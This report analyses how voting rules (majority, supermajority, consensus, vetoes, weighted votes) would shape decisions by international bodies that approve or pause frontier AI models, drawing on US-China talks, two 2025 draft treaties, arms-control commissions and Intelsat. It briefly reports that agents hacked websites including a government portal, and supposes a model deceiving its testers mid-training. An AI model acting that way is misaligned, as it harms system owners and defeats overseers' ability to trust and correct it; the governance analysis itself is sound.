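# Decision rules for joint international bodies that approve or block frontier AI models

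## What a joint approval body would decide

A joint body is an international organisation, with staff from more than one state, that has the power to approve or block frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. No such body exists as of December 2026, but several proposals would create one. Its evaluators would be technical experts who test a model and report or vote on whether it is safe enough. Whoever drafts the body's rules will have to decide what happens when the evaluators disagree. Disagreement seems likely, because the members would include states that compete in AI, and test results for a new model will often include evidence both for and against its safety.

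### Training, release and stopping

A developer might first ask the body for permission to start a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The model would not exist yet, so evaluators could not test it. They could judge only the developer's plans and record: how much computing power the run will use, how well the company guards its systems against theft, how its earlier and smaller models behaved, and which warning signs it promises to halt for. A vote on a training run would therefore depend on a forecast, and two competent people can draw different forecasts from the same plan.

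Evaluators can test a finished model directly. They can try to get it to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and they can watch how it behaves as an agent, carrying out tasks on computers with little supervision. The risks also depend on how the model is released. A company can later withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) it has published, because anyone can copy them. An evaluator might reasonably vote for one kind of release and against the other, so the motion's wording matters.

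The body might also have to decide whether to stop a run already under way or a model already in use. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A body that could only give permission in advance could not respond to such an incident. Disagreement among the evaluators would keep a model awaiting release from being released, but it would let a model they had been asked to stop keep running.

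### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are still far from forming a joint body in their talks on AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further exchange due by November, and a channel for communication about AI incidents. The White House text has Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", in place of "artificial intelligence". Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

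War on the Rocks (2026) treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and compares them with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes any enforcement or verification. An approval body would need the power to make developers comply and enough access to verify whether they had.

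The nearest thing to an approval body's work came up in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times reported the remark before the next summit, but news reports from the summit mention no completed exchange. Even if one takes place, a shared test method would give the two governments a common measurement, but they would still have to decide how bad a result must be to keep a model off the market.

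That summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting. Trump told the leaders there that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*), though he also granted that the technology had some bad elements that need careful management. Xi, by contrast, called for keeping AI under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He repeated this to Trump in their meeting and asked for closer coordination on safety risks, according to Chinese state media (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). China's official account of the meeting says Trump also called for cooperation, but it describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes,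 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

But a day later, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that no details had followed about their content, timing or how they would apply to the two countries. Bessent said the same day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.

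Trump's two statements may be compatible, since he objected to global regulation but described guardrails for "the two of us". If he is making that distinction, a body that grew out of these talks would begin with two members. With one vote each, a simple majority (more than half of the votes) would require both to agree, just as unanimity would. Most of the argument about voting rules begins only once third parties have votes. However, a few remarks are limited evidence for what such a body would look like. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told reporters before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and Trump's mention of guardrails, without any details, is weak evidence against Chan's view.

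Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants rich countries to agree on a "pact" with common AI standards at the Manchester summit in November 2027, but few people know what form it would take, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which cites Politico.

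### Nine evaluators, divided five to four

The same votes can approve or block a model, depending on the decision rule. Suppose nine evaluators examine a finished model whose developer wants to release it. Three come from State A, three from State B, and three are international members who represent neither. State A's evaluators vote to approve, State B's vote to block, and the international members split two to one for approval, so the vote is 5 to 4 in favor.

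Nobody can tell from the tally alone why the votes fell this way. State A's evaluators may be following their government's instructions, or they may have reached the same honest view after working together for years and running the same tests. The same is true of State B's. At the time of the vote, no panel member can prove which explanation is correct, so the rule has to give tolerable results in either case.

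The rule's drafters must make at least five choices, each of which can change the outcome even if no evaluator changes their mind. The first is who votes. If only the international members vote, the model passes 2 to 1. If only the two states' evaluators vote, they tie 3 to 3.

In a weighted vote, some members hold more votes than others, and the outcome can depend on which members those are. If each international member has two votes, approval wins by 7 to 5. If State B's evaluators have two votes each instead, perhaps because State B pays more of the budget, approval loses by 7 to 5.

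Most attention goes to how many votes approval needs and from whom. The table applies five common rules to the 5 to 4 split, with one vote for each evaluator.

| Rule | What approval needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes, so five of nine | Approved |
| Supermajority (a required share larger than a simple majority), set at two-thirds | Six of nine | Not approved |
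| Consensus | No member formally objects | Not approved if any of the four objects |
| Veto (one member's power to stop a decision alone), held by each state | Neither state uses its veto | Not approved if State B uses it |
| Concurrent majority (each of several groups must separately give enough support) | Two of three votes in each group | Not approved, since State B's group gives none |

On this split, only the simple majority rule is sure to let the model through. The other rules can all block it, but they can give different results on other splits. If two of State B's evaluators changed sides, the vote would be 7 to 2, and the model would pass under both the supermajority and the concurrent majority. A single formal objection would still prevent consensus, and State B's government could still use a veto against the advice of most of its own experts. Consensus is weaker than unanimity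 because an evaluator with doubts can keep quiet and let a decision pass without voting for it.

The drafters also have to set a default outcome for when neither approval nor blocking gets the votes it needs, because a failed motion to approve does not always block the model. Suppose the charter requires six votes for either result, and five members vote to approve while four vote to block. The vote is deadlocked, so the default applies. The four get the result they voted for if the default keeps the model unreleased, whereas the five get theirs if it lets the developer go ahead after ninety days.

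With nine voters and a simple majority, a tie can occur only if someone abstains or drops out. If one of the two international members who voted to approve had withdrawn over a conflict of interest, the vote would have been 4 to 4. Some institutions give the chair a casting vote, which is an extra or deciding vote used to break ties, so the choice of chair is important.

The last choice is who, if anyone, can overturn the result. It could be a council of governments, a court or a second panel. The evaluators know the model best, but the governments hold the authority, and a government that has just lost a 5 to 4 vote has a strong reason to seek an appeal.

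### False approvals and false blocks

The panel can err by approving a model that is too dangerous (a false approval) or by blocking one that is safe enough (a false block). A false approval may lead to a disaster, and nobody can recall weights that a company has already published. A false block will often do less harm, if the developer can return in a few months with better evidence. But it keeps a useful model from people who would have benefited, and a run of false blocks would give developers and their governments a reason to leave the body or work around it.

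Safe and dangerous models can produce much the same test results, so evaluators will sometimes misjudge both. Requiring more votes for approval lets fewer dangerous models through, but also fewer safe ones, because a safe model then fails if three or four evaluators have honest doubts about it.

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose that each of the nine evaluators votes to approve a safe model 80% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time, that they err independently, and that a model without enough votes stays blocked. If approval needs five votes, the panel approves about 10% of dangerous models and blocks about 2% of safe ones. If it needs seven, the panel approves 0.4% of dangerous models and blocks 26% of safe ones. If all nine must agree, the panel approves almost no dangerous models but blocks 87% of safe ones.

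It is generous to assume that the evaluators on a panel like this one would judge independently. If each group of three always voted as one, with the same 80% and 30% rates, a simple majority would approve about 22% of dangerous models and block about 10% of safe ones. Both errors would be more common than with nine separate judgements. Better tests and more time with the model would reduce both errors, which is a reason to care about the exchange of testing practice that Bessent expects, even though it involves no vote. Once the evaluators have formed their views, however, changing the number of votes needed can only reduce one error by increasing the other.

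### Four positions

There are four main positions on how a joint body should handle a split like this. The first, found in one treaty draft, is that a frontier model should go ahead only if every leading state consents, because a state that loses a vote on its own security may leave. The second, found in another draft, is that a council should decide by simple majority, supermajority or weighted vote, so that no single state can block the others. The third is that panels should include both national and international evaluators, with the international members casting the deciding votes when the states oppose each other. The fourth is that technical evaluators should report findings or probabilities instead of voting on a verdict as judges do.

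## The case for requiring each leading state's consent

A government that joins a joint body accepts outside control over a technology it considers vital to its security. Supporters of a consent rule argue that no major power will do this if its rivals can outvote it. It would stay out, or join and then disobey the first important vote it lost. The body could not force the United States or China to comply. If five of nine evaluators approved an American model that Beijing considered a threat, the vote would not reassure Beijing, and it might leave the body or try to sabotage the model.

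A consent rule lets each leading state block a model it fears. It also lets a rival block that state's own models more easily than a majority vote would. Supporters have to assume that each government would accept this in exchange for a veto over the other side's models.

The rule has another advantage when panel members may be acting on instructions. If State B's evaluators vote as their government tells them to, their votes at least show what that government will tolerate, and nobody has to work out whether the evaluators' doubts are honest.

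A simple model helps to show when a state would leave. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare what a state gets from keeping to an AI agreement with what it can expect from secretly breaking it and starting a race. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A state does better to stay as long as

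U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

where U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins. If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10%, a state gains by defecting only if it puts its chance of winning above 74%.

Their model has no voting rule, but the risk of being outvoted can be represented by lowering the agreement's value to a state. If the fear of hostile votes cut that value from 1 to 0.8, the state would gain by defecting whenever its chance of winning the race was above 59%. If the value fell to two-thirds, even odds would be enough. The conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous the state thinks a race would be. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and valued the agreement at 0.8, it would stay even if it were certain to win any race that did not end in catastrophe.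 The argument for requiring consent is therefore weakest when governments are most afraid of AI. It seems quite strong at present, when Trump is telling other leaders that he opposes global regulation.

### The November 2025 draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full treaty text that relies on consent, unlike a September 2025 draft treaty that relies on council votes. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task) until people know how to do so safely.

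Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the calculations performed. That limit is slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Most models needing approval would therefore be well behind the frontier. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would need a special exemption, for purposes such as medical technology or safety evaluations.

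The treaty would create an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body, which monitors training and chips. The Council appoints the technical body's Director-General for four years and can recall them. It makes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and a proposal without consensus fails. Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

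Scher and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for this design. They argue that no AI agreement would work without both countries, and that a small Council can change the rules faster than a large one. They add that consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits, since either member can refuse. This is an advantage only if the limits are strict to begin with, because either member could also refuse to tighten limits that turned out to be too loose.

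The draft partly addresses that problem by letting the Director-General immediately change the computing thresholds, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research when delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and any member can veto it.

Suppose researchers find a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computing power, and the Director-General cuts the limits to a tenth that afternoon. Every member country must apply the new limits at once. If China wants to keep the new limits but the United States does not, the old ones return after thirty days.

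The draft is unclear about whether a Council member can use its general veto during those thirty days. If it can veto an emergency change on the first day, the emergency power does not guarantee that the change will stay in force, but if it has to wait, the Director-General can bind a superpower for a month without its consent. The draft also has no rule on whether the Director-General may reissue the same change on day thirty-one. A government that took the consent argument seriously would want both points settled before it signed.

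Before each monitored run can start, inspectors representing the United States and China must also be at the training site, and both must approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. They must check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list, but nothing limits them to that check or requires them to give reasons.

This would also apply to a run in Britain, although the British government would have no vote on it. The argument against letting rivals outvote a state applies to Britain too, and Britain would have less protection than under a majority rule that gave it a seat. Scher and colleagues accept that other powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their interests, and they leave the Council's eventual membership to negotiation. But each new member would add another veto over the technical body.

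### Whether a veto can lift a pause

The inspectors' veto favors caution. If a company in State A wants to begin a monitored run and State B's inspector refuses to sign, the run does not start. State A cannot override the refusal, no matter how many experts support the run.

A veto over the technical body might have the opposite effect. Suppose both inspectors sign, and halfway through the run the technical body finds that the model is deceiving its testers. Under Article IV, paragraph 2(e), the body can order a pause "until it deems it safe" to continue. The pause is costing the company money, so State A vetoes the order. If the veto is valid, training resumes even though both the technical body and State B consider the run unsafe.

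The text gives good grounds for treating the veto as valid. Article III, paragraph 3(c), gives each Council member a veto over "decisions" by the technical body and lists no exceptions. An order to pause is a decision in the ordinary sense. The commentary on Article III also says that the technical body can act quickly but that any Council member can veto its decisions.

But paragraph 3(b) of the same article describes the veto as a power over the technical body's "recommendations", and an order is not a recommendation. Article IV also mentions the veto in its paragraph on exemptions but not in its paragraph on pauses. A lawyer for State B could argue that the omission was deliberate, and that the words "until it deems it safe" leave the decision to restart to the technical body alone.

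The draft does not settle whether the veto applies to the pause power. The case that it does seems somewhat stronger, because paragraph 3(c) sets out how decisions are made, and a general veto does not need repeating in every article. If it does apply, though, the pause power would be of little use against either of the two countries most likely to need pausing.

State B would then have few good options. The draft has no procedure for an inspector to withdraw a signature. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the Council's consensus, so State A could block it. Article XII lets a country take "protective actions" on its own, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, but only against activities that violate the treaty. A run with two valid signatures and a lawfully vetoed pause might not violate it. State B could also withdraw from the treaty, but it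 would have to give twelve months' notice and disable or hand over its large chip clusters.

One sentence in Article IV could fix this, either by excluding pause orders from the veto or by requiring both inspectors to sign again before a paused run resumes. State B would see that sentence as a natural part of a consent rule, since it never agreed to live with a model that behaves this way. State A might object that a foreign-staffed body could now halt a project important to its defense without its consent. Both governments would be relying on the principle of consent, so the drafters have to decide whether it protects a state mainly from its rivals' models or also from interference with its own.

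### Named approvers or "k of n" votes

Aarne and Petrie reach a similar decision rule in their study of a proposed security processor, which would be attached to AI chips and enforce rules about what the chips may compute. In their basic design, a small set of named "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each change to those rules. The alternative is a "k of n" vote, in which a change passes with k votes out of n.

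Aarne and Petrie prefer named approvers because the other members might collude against a state that cannot block a change alone. They could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly in that state, either over an unrelated political quarrel or to force a leading developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie know of no clear mechanism that would guarantee neutral rules, so they expect major states to bargain for enough votes to block any change, which would make those states approvers in practice.

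Whether a state can block alone depends on small differences in the threshold. With n members and a threshold of k votes, blocking takes n − k + 1 votes (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few). On the nine-member panel, a threshold of six means blocking takes four votes, so the other six evaluators could outvote State A's three. With a threshold of seven, three votes are enough to block, so each state has a veto as long as its evaluators vote together, even if the charter doesn't mention one.

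Aarne and Petrie also give a reason to prefer a supermajority vote that can overrule a single state. It could be a useful check on concentrated power if one country were about to use AI to dominate the rest. States might agree to this if they were sufficiently unsure which of them would be overruled. This argument seems stronger for middle powers than for the two leading states, the United States and China, which can already guess whose models the others would most want to restrain. Either might think differently if it expected to fall behind.

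Requiring all approvers to sign has other drawbacks. New restrictions would pass only if every approver thought the risk justified them, so the most risk-tolerant approver would determine how strict they were. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them will be very risk-tolerant, and it slows negotiations.

This holds for new restrictions on something already allowed. If all models stay blocked until every state agrees to release them, the most cautious state sets the level of restriction. Requiring unanimous consent can therefore produce a lax system or a strict one, depending on the default outcome. Aarne and Petrie consider the option of starting with very strict rules and allowing only changes that loosen them, but they note that this would make it impossible to add a restriction later if a new danger appeared.

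An approver can also demand unrelated concessions from the others by threatening not to sign new rules. In the basic design, each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and chips without a new set lock down, so one state's refusal would shut down everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the existing rules, which would take this power away from any single approver. With only three approvers, however, two could still refuse together and make demands of the third.

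The inspectors in the November 2025 draft would have a similar opportunity. Since the inspectors need not give reasons, China could hold up an American training run until Washington relaxed its export controls on chips, and the United States could do the same over trade. Each side's ability to retaliate might discourage this, but it might also lead both sides to keep blocking each other's runs.

Aarne and Petrie also consider the view that the veto is a good thing. AI development could affect the survival of humanity, so it might be reasonable to require the consent of every major stakeholder before it continues. They think the veto would be easier to accept if it applied only to chips used for research and development, because existing AI services would then keep running during a dispute.

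### What each further consent costs

Even without any bargaining, each additional consent required makes it more likely that an acceptable model will be blocked. Suppose that each state approves an acceptable model 90% of the time, and that the states judge independently. Then 81% of acceptable models (0.9 × 0.9) would pass if two consents were required, and 73% if three were. The table also shows what share of dangerous models would pass if each state mistakenly approved 30% of them, the rate assumed earlier for a single evaluator.

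| States that must consent | Acceptable models approved | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 81% | 9% |
| 3 | 73% | 3% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

On these assumptions, requiring a second state's consent is worthwhile for anyone who worries mainly about false approvals. It prevents 21 approvals per hundred dangerous models and adds 9 false blocks per hundred acceptable ones. Moving from three required consents to five prevents fewer than 3 more approvals per hundred dangerous models and adds 14 false blocks per hundred acceptable ones. This is a reason to keep the group of consenting states small, but a small group does nothing for the states left out.

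Real governments would probably not judge independently. If both relied on the same tests and always reached the same answer, requiring a second consent would add no safety and wrongly block no additional models. If they were rivals, State B might approve only 60% of State A's acceptable models, and then 54% of those models would get both consents. These false blocks would come from politics, so better tests would not reduce them.

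### Two arms-control commissions

The United States and Russia have long experience with bodies that can act only when both sides agree. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defenses against long-range missiles, created the Standing Consultative Commission. New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, created the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Both commissions settled technical details and discussed complaints but did not license weapons, so they are closer to a council that maintains an AI agreement than to a panel that judges a model.

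The New START commission could settle narrow technical questions in its early years. In February 2012, the two delegations decided that each country would share telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight, from one launch made in 2011 (U.S. Department of Defense, *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*, 2012). An agreement from the same day took effect as soon as both commissioners had signed it, and it referred unresolved questions about equipment demonstrations back to the commission (U.S. Department of Defense, 2012).

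That September the delegations agreed on how each side could acquire equipment to play back the other's recordings (Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, *Bilateral Consultative Commission Agreement Number 3*, 2012). On the same day they reached another agreement on equipment for detecting tampering (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Treaty text*, 2010). They signed a new decision on telemetry in February 2013 (*Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty*, 2013). An AI body would need similar agreements, such as on test equipment and on how much each side must disclose.

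Washington and Moscow also clarified some vague terms in the ABM Treaty. The Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) describes agreed statements on disputed issues such as what counted as testing "in ABM mode". Accusations of cheating were harder to handle. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the commission could not impose sanctions when the United States accused the Soviet Union in 1983 of a gross violation over a radar at Krasnoyarsk.

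In the 1990s the commission tried to draw a line between the missile defenses that the treaty restricted and the shorter-range defenses that it permitted. *Standing Consultative Commission Session Ends* (1996) reports that five states were still negotiating an initial agreement at the commission's 52nd session in June 1996. Cerniello's *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords* reports that they finished in August 1997, after nearly four years of talks. They signed the package that September, but it still needed domestic approval. The Clinton administration planned to send it to the Senate only after the Russian parliament had approved a separate arms treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000). The package had not taken effect when the United States left the ABM Treaty in June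 2002, and efforts to bring it into force then ended, according to the Arms Control Association.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a threshold left unchanged during four years of talks would end up 81 times too high. Their treaty's ban on research into better training methods is meant to slow this fall, but if the ban worked badly, the thirty-day emergency power would cover only a small part of the delay.

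The New START commission later stopped meeting. The two sides had planned a session in Cairo in late November 2022 to discuss a dispute over inspections. Russia postponed it the day before and refused to set a new date because of American actions over the war in Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The treaty's protocol required a meeting within 45 days of the requested date, but nobody could enforce the deadline. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) found that, as of the end of 2024, Russia had still not met its obligations to convene sessions or allow inspections. The treaty expired in 2026.

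The consent rule does not deserve all the blame for this. Russia stayed away because of a war, and outvoting it would not have opened its missile bases to American inspectors. Supporters of consent can fairly say the episode shows that outvoting a great power does little to compel it. But it also shows that a veto is not enough to keep a great power participating. A similar dispute could do more damage to the system in the November 2025 draft. If either the United States or China withdrew its inspectors, no new monitored training run could lawfully begin in any member country until they returned.

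## The case for majority, supermajority and weighted votes in a council

A council that can outvote a member can still act when that member refuses to cooperate. Suppose researchers find a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power, and every member except State A wants to lower the limit on training runs. Under a consent rule, State A can block the change or demand a trade concession in return for its agreement. Under a majority rule, the others can lower the limit without State A, so it gains no bargaining power by refusing. The case for majority voting is strongest when delay is dangerous but benefits one government.

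Under majority voting, any member can be outvoted, perhaps on a question that affects its security or its most valuable company. Drafters can reduce that risk by requiring more than a simple majority or by giving some members more votes than others.

### Decision costs and exploitation costs

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's book about how people would choose the rules of their own government, describes a trade-off in setting the number of votes a decision needs. Requiring more votes makes it less likely that the others will decide something that harms a given member, and under unanimity they can't. But reaching agreement then takes more time and bargaining, and the increase is steep near unanimity because each remaining holdout can demand concessions. The best threshold minimizes the combined burden of expected harm and bargaining. It need not be a simple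 majority, and it can be high for some subjects and low for others.

Eric Posner and Alan Sykes applied the idea to states in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014). They write that requiring a larger majority raises "decision costs", because more states must agree, and lowers "exploitation costs", because fewer states can be outvoted. The passage is quoted in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

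A hypothetical example shows how quickly decisions can become harder to reach. Suppose each member of a fifteen-state council independently has a 70% chance of supporting a proposed change.

| Votes needed, out of 15 | Chance that the change passes | Most members that can be outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 7 |
| 10 | 72% | 5 |
| 12 | 30% | 3 |
| 15 | 0.5% | 0 |

Real members would bargain over the wording before they voted, so fewer changes would fail than in the table. But bargaining takes time and effort, and with a fast-moving technology that may be a bigger problem than the failed changes.

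When a council votes on AI models, failing to decide also hurts someone. If a model stays blocked until enough members approve it, a high threshold exposes State A, where the developer is based, to obstruction, while protecting State B from a model it fears. Both governments could describe themselves as exploited, so the argument that a higher threshold protects minorities is incomplete.

Posner and Sykes predict that states with similar interests will choose lower voting thresholds than states with different ones. By that reasoning, a group of allies could accept majority votes, but members of a council that includes both the United States and China would want a rule close to unanimity.

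Historical practice gives some support to majority and weighted voting. Forethought's overview reports that around 45% of international organisations after the Second World War used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Small organisations and those concerned with security used unanimity more often, and an AI approval body might well be both. The overview is rough, because its author spent about twenty hours on it and took much of the information from conversations with language models.

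Other parts of the record are more favorable to majority voting. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries began to use it because unanimity was impractical. Their powers were narrow, and the technical experts who staffed them accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did. AI evaluators might accept it as readily, but their decisions would matter far more to governments than the unions' did.

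In a more recent survey, about a thousand delegates to some fifty organisations rated bodies that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems. These ratings are opinions rather than measured results, and consensus bodies may have harder problems to solve.

### Fifteen seats without a veto

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (September 2025) accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence. The draft is openly an illustration. Its drafters write that they are not well versed in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

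Like the November draft, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member states, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General.

The Executive Council would have fifteen seats. Five would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the conference would elect states from different regions to the other ten for two-year terms. The Security Council also has fifteen members, but its five permanent members would have no veto on the new council. Each member would have one vote. Most decisions would need a majority, but appointing or recalling the Director-General would need two-thirds.

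The draft also requires a two-thirds vote before the agency can exempt an activity from the 10²⁴ limit, and the Director-General must separately judge the activity safe. This vote is the closest the draft comes to a vote on a frontier model, since the secretariat's staff would handle the smaller supervised runs.

With all fifteen members voting, ten votes would be enough for an exemption. The ten elected members could therefore authorise a very large training run even if all five permanent members voted against it. This would satisfy anyone who thinks the great powers have too much control over AI. But the United States and China seem very unlikely to sign it, because both can veto Security Council decisions on other security questions.

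States have accepted majority votes more easily where they kept a veto over the consequences. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, decides most questions by majority. If the board finds that a state is breaking its commitments, it can refer the case to the Security Council, where the five permanent members can veto any action. The September draft would give its council more direct power. A majority could find a state in violation and then require it to accept more monitoring or give up AI hardware.

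The draft deals better with vetoed pauses. If monitoring reveals worrying behaviour, the agency can order a training run to stop, and no government can cancel the order alone. The council has "oversight" of the secretariat, but it is unclear whether that includes the power to reverse a pause. If it does, and all fifteen members vote, State A would need seven others to vote with it. State A could still disobey, but it would be openly breaking the treaty, whereas under the November draft it might be able to resume training lawfully.

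### Six votes out of fifteen

The council would use its fastest procedure for technical changes, such as a new limit on training runs. As in the November draft, the Director-General could make these changes immediately in an emergency, but they would last only thirty days unless the council extended them. The council would first seek consensus on an extension. If it had not reached consensus after 24 hours, a majority of the members "present and voting" would decide.

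Ten members make a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. If exactly ten attend and none abstain, six votes, or 40% of the council, are enough. Abstentions lower the number further. If four of the ten abstain, a vote of four to two is enough to change the training limit for every member state.

The rule for challenge inspections seems stricter. Article III requires only a majority, but Article X specifies a majority "of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight of the fifteen members, however many attend. Inspecting a suspicious building could therefore take more votes than changing the worldwide limit on training runs, which the drafters may not have intended.

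The quorum also lets an outnumbered group block a proposal. Suppose nine members want to keep an emergency limit and six oppose it. If the six attend, they lose the vote. If they stay away, the nine who remain are too few for a quorum, so the council cannot vote and the limit lapses after thirty days. Six members can therefore defeat a proposal by not attending, whereas it takes eight when everyone attends and votes.

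If every decision needed eight votes out of fifteen, with no separate quorum, six members could never decide for the rest, and no member would gain by boycotting a meeting.

A low voting threshold can also make it easier to loosen the rules. Six votes could raise the training limit tenfold, just as they could cut it to a tenth. The draft offers some protection because only the secretariat, through the Director-General, can propose technical changes. But ten members could vote to replace a Director-General they found too cautious, and seven might be enough at a minimum quorum, depending on whether "two-thirds" refers to all members or only to those present.

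The voting rules themselves are much harder to change, because that requires a treaty amendment, which fails if one member state rejects it. Buchanan and Tullock favoured a similar division, with unanimity for the basic rules and something less for everyday decisions. Requiring unanimity for amendments assures each state that the others cannot reduce its voting rights later. It also means that the states would need to notice a mistake like the boycott problem before they signed, because afterwards any one of them could block the repair.

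### How the two drafts differ

The September and November drafts share much of their structure, but they give almost opposite answers on voting.

| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Initial council | Fifteen states | The United States and China |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Emergency change after thirty days | Continues if a majority approves | Continues only if both states approve |
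| Challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Order to pause a training run | No state can veto it | One state may be able to veto it |

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for the design of the November draft: no agreement would work without both countries, a small council can act faster, and consensus makes it harder to pressure the council into relaxing the limits. The first reason shows why both countries must join, but it supports a veto only if one of them would refuse to join without it. That seems likely at present but could change if both came to fear AI more than they fear each other.

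The argument about speed is weaker. Two states can agree in an afternoon, but the November draft has no procedure for ending a disagreement, which could last years. The September council must vote after a day. At the 90% approval rate assumed earlier, two states would both accept a change 81% of the time, while a majority of fifteen would almost always accept it.

The third reason is the best. Under the November draft, a temporary majority cannot loosen limits that one of the two leading states still wants. The September draft could offer similar protection if it required more votes to raise a limit than to lower one. Its low threshold would then apply to lowering limits, where speed matters most for safety.

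Neither draft can guarantee that a great power will obey after it loses a vote. Both drafts require a state that withdraws to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the September draft also lets other states use force against it afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence. These rules might keep a small state in the treaty, but the United States and China could probably ignore them. Some proposals therefore give the largest states more votes than others.

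### Intelsat's weighted votes

The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a global system of communications satellites. Members' quotas, listed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), set both their share of the costs and their votes. The quotas reflected members' use of the system, as estimated from telephone traffic. The United States had 61 of 100 votes, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.

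Intelsat's governing committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary matters, so the United States, with 61 votes to the other members' combined 39, could decide them alone. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in total. Nothing on the list could therefore pass without both the United States and some of the other members.

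Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes, so even with their support the United States needed at least 4 more, which had to come from Europe. But if the committee had not decided after sixty days, the required margin on some of these matters fell from 12.5 to 8.5, which the three non-European partners could supply exactly. The European members could therefore delay a contract or a launch by voting together, but they could not block it permanently. Britain had 8.4 votes, 0.1 too few to supply the lower margin by itself.

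Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says these numbers were deliberate. The United States had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to the Europeans, and the lower margin was meant to prevent a permanent European block. (The report gives the American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex gives 61.0%.) New members could take up to 17% of the votes, which would have reduced everyone else's share in proportion but still left the United States with about 50.6%.

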